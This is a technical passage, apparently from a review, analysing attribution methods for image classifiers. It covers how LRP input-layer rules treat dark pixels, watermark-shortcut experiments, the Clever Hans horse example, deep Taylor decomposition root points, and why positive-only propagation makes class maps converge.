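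This isn't very practical as an attack, because someone would need control over both the preprocessing and the network's biases, and the cat would be visible in the shifted input as well as in the map. According to the paper, a person would notice the manipulation in an image, so the greater concern is sound and language, where inspection is harder.

It also acknowledges that normalising the data could undo these shifts. Subtracting the average image removes any constant shift. Inversion then does no harm to gradient × input either, because the pixel value and the gradient both change sign and their product stays the same. But zero now stands for the average colour rather than for "nothing there", so an object of roughly that colour can still be affected, as Brocki and Chung's grey owls show.

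If two networks give identical scores for every input, their plain gradients are also identical, because equal functions have equal derivatives. The paper therefore goes too far when it suggests that none of the three methods that passed would be invariant if the networks had different weights but identical predictions. Guided Backpropagation can give different results for such networks, because its rule depends on how the network computes its scores.

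### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The two digit networks compute the same function, so any difference between their maps comes from the encoding. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) instead studied photographs, using networks that had learned different things. They asked whether attribution maps reflect those differences or mainly the appearance of the test image.

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made three training sets:

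- **Informative watermark.** A translucent white logo with some text appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Uninformative watermark.** The same logo appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats.
- **No watermark.**

For each set they trained small convolutional networks with five random initialisations on each of five splits of the data. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat (50% for guessing).

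The networks trained with an informative watermark scored 92.3% on test images like their training images, but only 79.0% on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained with an uninformative watermark scored about 89% on both test sets. The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and the second had not.

Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps of the networks' outputs for 1,440 test images, each with and without the watermark. For every map, they divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the average watermark pixel received twice as much absolute attribution as the average pixel in the image. The table gives the mean ratios for the cat images with both LRP rules.

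| Watermark in training | LRP-ε, test image without watermark | LRP-ε, with watermark | LRP-αβ, without watermark | LRP-αβ, with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| Uninformative | 1.08 | 1.76 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.19 | 2.32 | 1.13 | 3.18 |

The watermark received a lot of attribution in all three groups, and the most in the networks trained without it. Its presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% or 3%.

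| Method | Variance explained by the watermark's presence in the test image | Variance explained by informative or uninformative training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

(Gradient SHAP is a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients. The first column of percentages covers all three training sets.)

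Two calculations that don't use the network gave similar results. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variance for a simple edge-detection filter and 51% for the raw pixel values. Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on salience (high intensity or strong local contrast in the image) and much less on what the network has learned.

However, the figure of 2 or 3% understates the effect of training. The analysis pools images with and without the watermark, and the large gap between these groups accounts for most of the total variance. For the watermarked cats alone, we estimate from the published means and standard errors that training explains about 16% of the variance for LRP-ε and 19% for LRP-αβ. The same calculation with all the cat images gives about 3% for both, in agreement with the paper. So the maps contain some information about the shortcut, but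 too little to help someone who has only one map and no second network to compare it with.

### The same photographs with inverted colours

A white watermark makes pixels brighter and adds sharp edges. To separate these two effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, training new networks on images in which 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The watermark's edges were as strong as before, but it now lowered the pixel values. The new networks performed about as well as the original ones.

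| Method | Effect of the watermark on its share of attribution, ordinary encoding | Effect with inverted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | higher | lower |
| Gradient SHAP | higher | lower |
| Integrated Gradients | higher | lower, or no visible change without watermarks in training |
| LRP-αβ | higher | higher |
| Deconvolution | higher | higher |
| Raw pixel values | higher | lower |
| Edge filter | higher | higher |

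The account of LRP-αβ isn't quite consistent. The results section reports an increase for all three training sets, but the discussion mentions it only for the set with the informative watermark and the set without watermarks, not the one with the uninformative watermark.

For LRP-ε, the reversal held even in the networks that had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. A change of encoding that no viewer would see caused the watermark to receive less attribution than the ordinary fur or background in the same place.

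This also makes "salience" a doubtful name for the cause. Inverting the encoding changed the size of the stored numbers but not how much the watermark stands out to a person, so the results for LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP are closer to input bias as Brocki and Chung define it. Salience better describes the results for LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, which followed the edges in both encodings.

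### Animals and vehicles at three levels of lightness

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs. They used 15,000 images of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. These networks received each pixel's hue, lightness and saturation, on scales from 0 to 1, instead of its red, green and blue values.

Clark and colleagues adjusted the lightness of each image to one of three distributions, whose averages were one third, one half and two thirds. In one training set they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, which made lightness a clue to the class. In another they darkened a quarter and lightened a quarter of each class. In the third they gave every image the middle distribution.

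The networks trained with the lightness clue scored 96.8% on similar test images and 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the class. But the share of attribution given to the lightness channel depended mainly on the test image. It was higher for lightened images and lower for darkened ones, whatever the training set. This was true of Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and both LRP rules.

Gradient × input would behave in the same way. If the gradients stayed the same, doubling the average lightness from one third to two thirds would double the products in that channel. The darkened images had smaller lightness values than the lightened ones but were just as informative, since each kind was equally strong evidence for one of the classes.

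Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the pixel values, was the exception. In the networks without the clue, it showed no noticeable difference between dark, normal and light images. In the networks with the clue, it gave lightness a higher share for both darkened and lightened images. A method meant to reveal what a network has learned should behave this way, but Deconvolution didn't do better than the others in the watermark experiment.

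Multiplication by the input is the obvious explanation, but the study doesn't test it directly, because deconvolution and LRP also treat the hidden layers differently. Comparing the plain gradient with gradient × input in the same networks would have isolated the effect of the multiplication, but Clark and colleagues tested neither method.

When colour is encoded as hue, lightness and saturation, hue is an angle on the colour wheel, and red lies at both ends of the scale. Two almost identical reds can therefore have hues of 0 and nearly 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the first red's hue zero attribution, while the second's gets almost the full value of its gradient.

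### Why the two LRP rules might differ

Clark and colleagues don't derive the difference between LRP-ε and LRP-αβ from the rules, but the formulas suggest an explanation.

The watermark changes a pixel value x to 1 − k(1 − x), where k is between 0.2 and 0.4 in the logo and the text. In the inverted encoding, this multiplies the stored value by k. With k = 0.2, a mid-grey pixel rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the ordinary encoding and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in the inverted one. LRP-ε with a small ε is close to gradient × input, so if the gradients stayed the same, the pixel's attribution would rise by 80% in the ordinary encoding and fall by 80% in the inverted one.

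LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately, and if all of a unit's inputs shrink by the same factor, that factor cancels. Suppose a first-layer unit has a bias of 1 and two input pixels with weights of 3 and −1. Both pixels fall from 0.5 to 0.1, while the unit's relevance stays at 1. The version of LRP-αβ in the table uses α = 2 and β = 1 and leaves the bias out of the sums.

| | LRP-0, pixels at 0.5 | LRP-0, pixels at 0.1 | LRP-αβ, pixels at 0.5 | LRP-αβ, pixels at 0.1 |
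|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel with weight 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Pixel with weight −1 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −1 | −1 |
| Bias | 0.50 | 0.83 | none | none |

LRP-0 leaves more relevance with the bias when the stored values are darker. Under LRP-αβ, the pixels receive the same amount of relevance whatever their overall level. The attribution of an area then depends mostly on the relevance of the first-layer units above it. Those units often respond to edges, which the inversion leaves intact, so the watermark would receive attribution in both encodings.

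The same reasoning fits the lightness experiment, where LRP-αβ did follow the brightness. In that experiment, only lightness changed, while hue and saturation stayed fixed. As lightness rises, its values make up a larger part of the sums and receive a larger share of the relevance.

This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and nobody has tested it on these networks. The cancellation is exact only if all of a unit's inputs lie under equally opaque parts of the watermark, which isn't the case at the watermark's edges. The outcome also depends on how the software treats the bias and on the rule for the first layer, which Clark and colleagues don't specify. If that rule didn't use the pixel values, the result would need less explaining. They also ran the two variants in different libraries, Captum for LRP-ε and Zennit for LRP-αβ, so some of the difference could come from the implementations.

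### Does a high attribution have to mean an informative feature?

Clark and colleagues judge each method by whether it assigns importance to features statistically associated with the class. LRP isn't guaranteed to do this, because a feature can affect the score without being associated with the class.

They describe such a case themselves. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, and another is the noise alone. The best network subtracts the second from the first. The second input carries no information about the class on its own, but it contributes to every score, so a correct account of the contributions has to include it. Clark and colleagues call this a suppressor. An uninformative watermark that partly covers a dog could also be a suppressor, since a network may need to recognise the watermark to remove its effect.

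A similar defence applies to the networks trained without watermarks, which had the highest ratios. Their performance fell from 89.8% on clean images to 84.7% on images where most of the dogs and few of the cats had the watermark. The unfamiliar watermark influenced their scores, so a high attribution may have been accurate. But a user looking for shortcuts still can't tell from the map whether a watermark merely disturbs the network or is something the network has learned to rely on. The defence also doesn't apply to the results with inverted colours, where changing the encoding reversed the direction of the effect.

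Taking absolute values is a more serious limitation because it removes the sign, which should carry much of the information about a shortcut. If the model treats a watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's attributions should be mainly positive when we explain "dog" and negative when we explain "cat". A watermark without a consistent role could have a mixture of signs. Attributions of 5 and −5 sum to zero, but their mean absolute value is 5, the same as for two attributions of 5.

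Delzer and Bender (2026) show some signed maps in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a network to recognise smiling faces and put a watermark on every photograph, usually a bold one for smiling people and a faint one for the others. In the LRP maps they show, a bold watermark counts as strong evidence for "smiling" and as evidence against "not smiling". But these are selected pictures, and there is no comparison network for which the watermark was uninformative. Repeating Clark and colleagues' analysis with signed totals would show whether the sign distinguishes a shortcut from a distraction.

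The study is also narrower than its title suggests, since it covers only small convolutional networks with default settings and doesn't include RectGrad. RectGrad's final multiplication should make it sensitive to inversion in the same way as gradient × input, but its thresholds might remove some of the watermark's gradients in the hidden layers. Clark and colleagues also didn't control for the cats and dogs in the images, and they say the animals may have received at least as much attribution as the watermark.

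### The horse and the source tag

Clark and colleagues criticise one of the best-known successes of LRP. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. On some of the horse pictures, the LRP map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the source of the photograph. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

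According to Clark and colleagues, this story combines two separate observations, that the map highlighted the tag and that the tag was more common on horses. In their own networks, a watermark received extra attribution even when it was unrelated to either class. So a bright spot over the tag would not be enough to show that the classifier relied on it.

The map led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the tag, but they also tested its effect directly. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These tests show that the classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable.

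They also explained a neural network's decision on the same kind of picture. The network's map highlighted the horse and the rider, and cutting out the tag hardly affected the network's output. If attributions followed only visible features, the tag should have stood out in both models' maps. This comparison counts against the strongest version of the salience argument, but the two models required different LRP rules, so it isn't a clean test.

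The horse classifier was a Fisher vector model, not a neural network. It summarises many small patches of the image and classifies the summary. For the patches, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a "flat" rule that divides relevance equally among the inputs, so multiplying by bright pixel values can't explain the highlighted tag. Clark and colleagues say they chose the LRP settings behind the original watermark finding. But their networks and first-layer calculation differ from those in the horse case, so their experiment is better read as a warning about similar claims than as a failed replication.

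Lapuschkin and colleagues also report an inconspicuous shortcut, which they found by grouping the maps of many images with a clustering method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For the class "aeroplane", one group of the neural network's maps highlighted the padding at the edges of the picture, which mostly continued a plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. An edge filter would have found little in the padding, so LRP can sometimes highlight an informative feature that isn't salient. However, looking through the individual maps had not revealed this shortcut, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled when the shortcut was a complex feature or when very few training images lacked the usual link between shortcut and class.

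## Which LRP input-layer rules can score a dark pixel?

Brocki and Chung fixed RectGrad by leaving out its last step. The same fix isn't available for LRP because the pixel's value is part of the contribution x_i · w_ij, so the first layer needs a different rule. Three rules can give relevance to a pixel stored as zero. The z^B rule compares the pixel with the lowest or highest possible pixel value, while the w² and flat rules ignore the pixel's value.

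The common rules assume that a feature is relevant if the classifier reacts to it and the feature is present. Samek and colleagues, who find this intuitive, state it for a linear classifier and write presence as x_p > 0. Treating a positive value as presence works for hidden ReLU units but not for pixels, since a dark object can be present where the pixel value is zero.

### Expanding a unit around a root point

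The z^B and w² rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proposed because the choice of LRP rules had been mainly heuristic. The theory uses a first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation behind the gradient map, but takes it around a root point x̃, an input at which the function is zero. Montavon and colleagues define the relevance of input i as

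R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x̃

The root point acts as the baseline. In their illustration, the function detects buildings, and the root point is the input photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the blurred photograph from the original leaves only the building.

Finding a good root point for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. Take an active ReLU unit j whose relevance equals its activation:

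1. Start at the actual input and move along a direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. This is the root point.
2. Expand the unit there. Its gradient is its weights, so input i receives w_ij · (x_i − x̃_i).
3. Substitute the root point, which gives R_i←j = v_i · w_ij / (Σ_k v_k · w_kj) · R_j.

Each direction produces a different rule. Montavon and colleagues choose it so that the root point is itself a permitted input:

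| Permitted inputs | Direction v_i | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| any number | w_ij | w² |
| zero or above | x_i if w_ij > 0, otherwise 0 | z+ |
| from l_i to h_i | x_i − l_i if w_ij > 0, x_i − h_i if w_ij < 0 | z^B |

In a unit without a bias, LRP-0 corresponds to the search direction v_i = x_i, which scales the whole input towards zero. A pixel that is already zero doesn't change, so it receives no relevance.

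In a deeper network, a hidden unit's relevance no longer equals its activation. The theory assumes it is the activation times a positive number that hardly changes with the input. That number cancels from the fraction in step 3, so the same formulas apply.

### The rule for bounded pixels

The z^B rule is

R_i←j = q_ij / (Σ_k q_kj) · R_j, where q_ij = x_i · w_ij − l_i · w_ij⁺ − h_i · w_ij⁻

Here l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest values that pixel i can have. If the weight is positive, q_ij is (x_i − l_i) · w_ij, and if it is negative, q_ij is (x_i − h_i) · w_ij. In both cases q_ij is the most by which a change to that one pixel could lower the unit's pre-activation. On a scale from 0 to 1:

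| Pixel | q_ij with weight 1 | q_ij with weight −1 | x_i · w_ij with weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 (white) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A black pixel still gets a q_ij of zero from a unit that responds to brightness there, which is reasonable, but it gets the largest possible q_ij from a unit that responds to darkness. A pixel of any brightness can get a nonzero q_ij from some unit.

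For the darkness detector, f(x) = ReLU(1 − x), q is 1 − x. Its only pixel receives the entire score, which is 1 for black, 0.5 for mid-grey and 0 for white, where the unit is off. The root point is a white pixel. In the unit that detects a dark centre in a bright surround, both pixels have q = 1, so each receives half the score, whereas LRP-0 gave the centre nothing.

The rule also doesn't depend on how the input is encoded. Adding the same constant to every pixel value and both bounds leaves the differences in q_ij unchanged. Inverting the input swaps the bounds and flips the signs of the weights, which also leaves q_ij unchanged. A mid-grey pixel has q = 0.5 for a weight of 1 or −1 even if its encoded value is zero, so an owl's grey plumage can receive relevance.

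This works only if the bounds are on the same scale as the network's input. Suppose preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25. Black is then −2 and white is 2, so those are the correct bounds. If someone leaves them at 0 and 1, a black pixel with a weight of 1 has q = −2, although q should never be negative.

The z^B rule can't show that a pixel counts against a unit. For example, the unit ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 1.5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. LRP-0 gives the two pixels relevances of 2 and −0.5, but the z^B rule gives them 1.2 and 0.3. The second pixel's relevance is positive because the pixel is darker than white, and a white pixel would have lowered the activation further. Someone who thinks of black as "nothing there" would expect a negative number. The rule adds no negative signs of its own, but a pixel can still receive negative relevance when the unit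 above it has negative relevance.

### The detector's positive bias

Montavon and colleagues proved that the z^B rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative. The proof covers a network with one layer of ReLU units whose outputs are added up, and it requires that l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i and that no bias is positive. The darkness detector meets the first condition, since its pixels range from 0 to 1, but its bias of 1 violates the second.

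The two conditions guarantee a root point within the permitted range because they ensure that the unit is off when every pixel has its least favourable value. The detector has a root point even though the conditions don't guarantee one, because a white pixel gives 1 − 1 = 0. It is therefore legitimate for its black pixel to receive the full relevance.

Other units with positive biases cause problems for the z^B rule. ReLU(1.5 − x) outputs 1.5 for a black pixel and 0.5 for a white one. The rule assigns the entire 1.5 to the black pixel, although making that pixel white would lower the output by only 1. For ReLU(1 + x) with a black pixel, the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias, and q is zero, so the rule has to divide zero by zero.

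When Montavon and colleagues applied the method to existing image classifiers, they added positive biases to the denominator, treating each as an additional unit that can receive relevance. This solves the second case, because the bias now receives all the relevance. But it also reduces the relevance of the darkness detector's black pixel from 1 to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

It also brings back the dependence on the encoding:

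| Input encoding | Network | Bias | Black pixel, bias in denominator | Black pixel, original z^B rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | ReLU(0.5 − x) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whether a network meets the condition on bias terms therefore depends partly on how the image is encoded. The condition requires every first-layer unit to be off for an all-zero image. The darkness detector meets it when zero means white, but not when zero means black.

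### Ignoring the pixel's value

The w² rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

R_i←j = w_ij² / (Σ_k w_kj²) · R_j

The w² rule follows from choosing the root point closest to the actual input when inputs can have any value. The flat rule, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used for image patches, gives each of a unit's n inputs R_j / n. If a unit has two inputs with weights of 3 and −1, the w² rule gives them 90% and 10% of its relevance, and the flat rule gives each 50%.

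Both rules assign the darkness detector's whole score to its pixel. But they can also credit a dark pixel that did nothing. Take the brightness detector ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with a white pixel, x₁ = 1, and a black pixel, x₂ = 0:

| Rule | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 | 0 |
| z^B | 1 | 0 |
| w² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| flat | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The w² rule is derived from the root point (0.5, −0.5), so it compares the image with one that contains a pixel darker than black. In the theory, the rule is therefore reserved for unbounded inputs.

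The two rules also lose detail. A convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image, and the w² rule spreads the filter's relevance over that patch in the same pattern for every picture, wherever an object's outline falls within it. The flat rule also ignores the filter's weights, so even a pixel with zero weight gets a share. Any finer detail in the map must come from the overlap of neighbouring patches.

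Squared weights and equal shares also discard sign information, since they are always positive. The map therefore can't show whether the unit responds more strongly to a dark or a bright pixel, or whether the actual pixel matched that preference.

### Digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues compared the rules on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Digits from 4 to 9 served as distractors. They kept all biases at zero or below during training, as the theory requires. Black pixels had the value −0.5 and white pixels 1.5, so zero was a dark grey.

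The map of squared gradients put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. The w² rule gave blurred maps that didn't align perfectly with the digits. Maps from the z^B rule were also blurred, but complete and well aligned. These are judgements by eye. Measurements also showed that the relevances added up to the score and stayed positive under both rules, which the proofs already guaranteed.

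The result supports choosing z^B over w² to get maps that line up better with the image. It provides little information about dark evidence, because the digits were light strokes on black. Brocki and Chung's black-square classifier would be a better test, since the location of the dark evidence is known.

Montavon and colleagues then used the z^B rule for the first layer of CaffeNet and GoogleNet, and the z+ rule for all other layers. In a photograph of a volcano, relevance appeared on both sides of the mountain's outline. They consider this correct because a network needs both sides of an edge to detect it. The dark-centre unit behaves the same way under the z^B rule.

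The paper's supplement compares these maps with those of LRP-αβ and LRP-ε. The older rules gave sharper maps and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but their best settings differed between networks. The maps based on deep Taylor decomposition also showed more of a grid pattern, caused by the stride of the first layer's filters. The comparison also changes the hidden-layer rules, so it can't isolate the effect of the z^B rule.

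### Which configurations have the blind spot

The first-layer rule determines whether a pixel stored as zero can receive relevance. The rules for later layers determine how much relevance reaches each first-layer unit, but they can't restore a share that the first-layer rule sets to zero.

| Rule in the first layer | Pixel stored as zero | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ or z+ | always gets zero | depends on the input encoding |
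| z^B | gets relevance unless its colour is the least favourable one for the unit | no evidence against a unit |
| z^B with positive biases in the denominator | the same, but the bias takes a share | depends on the input encoding |
| w² | gets relevance wherever its weight isn't zero | can credit irrelevant pixels |
| flat | always gets an equal share | ignores the weights too |

The second column assumes that the unit has relevance to pass on and that the range of pixel values includes zero.

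The label "LRP-αβ" or "LRP-ε" is therefore not enough to tell whether a map has the blind spot, since it may describe only the hidden layers. Montavon and colleagues originally recommended the z+ rule only for the layers above the first and allowed z^B or w² for the first. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), an overview by LRP's developers, also discusses how to choose a rule for each layer. Anyone publishing a map needs to state its first-layer rule and, for z^B, the bounds and the treatment of biases.

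### Does the theory determine the rule?

Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to give LRP a firmer basis than trial and error. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that it fails to do so because it leaves the choice of root points open.

The dark-centre unit, ReLU(x_surround − x_centre), is enough to illustrate the problem. With a white surround and a black centre, its output is 1. Any image in which the two pixels are equally bright is a root point:

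| Root point | Relevance of surround | Relevance of centre |
|---|---|---|
| both pixels black | 1 | 0 |
| both pixels mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both pixels white | 0 | 1 |

All three root points are permitted images, and in each row none of the relevances is negative and they add up to the output. LRP-0 gives the first row, including the zero for the black pixel, and the z^B and w² rules give the second. The flat rule also fits the general formula if no weight is zero, because the direction v_i = 1/w_ij makes all the shares equal. The mid-grey root point is closest to the actual image, which is a possible reason to prefer it, but the z^B root point isn't generally the closest one because the search for it is limited to a single line.

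Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points of a deep ReLU network stay constant when the input changes slightly, the relevances take the form of the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient × input, although the theory was meant to provide something more stable than the gradient. They also prove that if the root points vary with the input, the way they vary affects the relevances in the layers below. The theory hardly restricts this variation, so they conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

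They also object that root points often lie too far from the input. The expansion is exact only if some path connects the root point to the input without the network's gradient changing along it. Expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where this holds. To check whether the usual rules stay within that region, they tested 1,000 random inputs on a three-layer network with ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases. LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z+ all produced some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. At some of these points, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so they can't explain the output. One counterexample is enough to refute a general guarantee, so the network didn't need to be trained, but the test doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

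Montavon and colleagues say that banning positive biases makes an input of all zeros a root point. Sixt and Landgraf object that the gradient there can be zero. For example, ReLU(x − 1) outputs 2 at x = 3, but an expansion around x = 0 attributes none of that output to x. The objection is correct but hardly affects the single-layer rules. They expand around the nearest root along the line, here x = 1, and use the gradient from the active side, which gives 1 × (3 − 1) = 2.

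LRP's developers had already acknowledged part of the problem. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues write that many root points may be reachable in a large network but only a few are meaningful, such as those that are close to the input and resemble real data. They note that in a ReLU network without biases, a dimmed copy of the image is always a valid reference point. Dimming it almost to zero gives an explanation that conserves relevance, but the reference point is then usually far from the image, and they blame this distance for spurious negative relevance. They raised these points against expanding the whole network at once, before Sixt and Landgraf showed that a similar freedom to choose the reference point remains when expanding it layer by layer, so the points don't answer the objection.

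The objection is a convincing criticism of the claim that deep Taylor decomposition validates LRP maps. It matters less for choosing the z^B rule at the pixels, because that choice doesn't depend on the theory. The rule gives each pixel a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to how much the pixel could have lowered the unit's pre-activation, and users can decide whether they want to know this. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2019 overview advises users to ask which kind of explanation people find easiest to understand.

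### Naming the baseline instead

In Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the user explicitly chooses a baseline image x′ as the reference, and the attributions divide the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, f(x) − f(x′). For the dark-centre unit, black, mid-grey and white baselines give exactly the three rows in the table of root points.

Sarpong and Commey classify both methods by the question "Compared to what?" but list LRP only under the question of what quantity it propagates. The root points show that LRP's rules also make a comparison, though a less visible one. The z^B rule compares a pixel with black for one unit and with white for another, so there is no single baseline image to look at.

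Subtracting the baseline's score also removes the problem with biases. Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that, in DeepLIFT, a bias term is the same for the image and the reference, so it cancels and absorbs no relevance. They add that choosing the reference for Integrated Gradients remains difficult and ideally requires knowledge of the subject.

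With a uniform baseline, pixels of the baseline's colour get zero attribution, and changing the colour only changes which pixels are affected. The z^B rule is therefore useful when no particular image can serve as the "nothing there" baseline. When such an image exists, such as the photograph before someone added a black square, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT can use it as the baseline, and their attributions then divide the change in score caused by the square among the pixels.

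## What is lost when only positive signals are passed back?

The z^B rule lets a dark pixel receive relevance, but many hidden-layer rules pass back only positive contributions. This makes the maps cleaner but also removes information from the layers near the output, which distinguish one class from another. The maps for two classes in the same picture can then be almost identical.

### Two ways to check a map

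Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed the parameter randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The experimenter replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working down, and recalculates the saliency map after each step. The network's scores soon become meaningless, so a map that explains them should change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed.

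A class sensitivity test changes the class being explained while keeping the network and the image fixed. The choice of class affects the backward pass only at the top, where it selects one score and the weights that lead to it. Both tests therefore measure whether a change near the output reaches the pixels.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because a program that ignored the network and output new random noise each time would pass both.

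### Why blended patterns become alike

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why the z+ rule fails. They write each layer's rule as a matrix Z, with one column for each unit. The column lists the fractions of its relevance that the unit passes to the units below. The whole backward pass is then a product:

R_pixels = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n · R_output

Each column of Z₁ is the pattern that one first-layer unit leaves on the pixels. A second-layer unit leaves a blend of those patterns, and a third-layer unit leaves a blend of the second-layer blends. Under the z+ rule no fraction is negative, so units can only add patterns, not subtract them, and the blends become more alike with every layer.

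Suppose every layer has two units, whose columns are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Class 1 starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class 2 with all of it on the second.

| Number of layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) |
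| 10 | (0.6667, 0.3333) | (0.6666, 0.3334) |

The product approaches a matrix whose columns are both (2/3, 1/3). This matrix turns relevance (a, b) at the top into (a + b) · (2/3, 1/3), so the first pixel gets twice as much as the second whatever a and b are.

A matrix whose columns are all multiples of a single column c has rank one. It equals c·γᵀ, where γ lists the multiples, and it turns any vector v into (γ·v) · c. The later layers affect only the number γ·v, which rescales the whole map. Software normally rescales maps before displaying them, so only the sign of this number remains visible. If the class score is negative, the map's colours switch.

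Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices in the sequence approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. They track the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Each new column is a non-negative combination of the old ones, so it lies in the cone between them and the widest angle can never grow. They then show that, under these conditions, the angle shrinks to zero.

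The identity matrix is one of those cases. Its columns are orthogonal, so each unit passes its relevance to a separate unit below. Convolutional layers come close to this, because a filter covers only a small patch of the image. With 1 × 1 filters, relevance stays at the same position in the image, so the patterns converge separately at each one. With overlapping 3 × 3 filters, they also converge across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

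Strictly, the theorem concerns infinitely many layers. To see how fast the columns converge, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

The surviving pattern c still depends on the image and on the lower layers, so maps of different images look different. They mainly show the edges and textures that the early layers respond to. The z^B and w² rules don't help, since their fractions are also non-negative and the theorem covers them too.

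### The same network under LRP-0 and z+

A small network shows what subtraction contributes. Let x₁ = x₂ = 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂)

S₁ = 2h₁ − h₂, S₂ = 3h₁ − 2h₂

All four values are 1. While both hidden units are active, the formulas simplify to S₁ = x₁ and S₂ = x₂. In both layers, the columns are (2, −1) and (3, −2) under LRP-0, and both are (1, 0) under the z+ rule.

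| Rule | Relevance of (x₁, x₂) for S₁ | Relevance of (x₁, x₂) for S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| z+ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Setting x₂ to zero leaves S₁ at 1 and lowers S₂ from 1 to 0, yet the z+ rule gives both classes the same map, in which x₂ has no relevance. LRP-0 distinguishes the classes by subtracting a multiple of one hidden unit's pattern from a multiple of the other's: 3 · (2, −1) − 2 · (3, −2) = (0, 1). This result lies outside the cone of non-negative combinations of the two patterns.

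The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0, because LRP-0's matrices contain negative entries. Negative entries alone don't guarantee class sensitivity, since some chains of matrices that contain them also converge to a single direction. The evidence that LRP-0 avoids this convergence in real networks is experimental. LRP-αβ with β above zero is an intermediate case, with negative entries that are given less weight.

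### Why RectGrad fails differently

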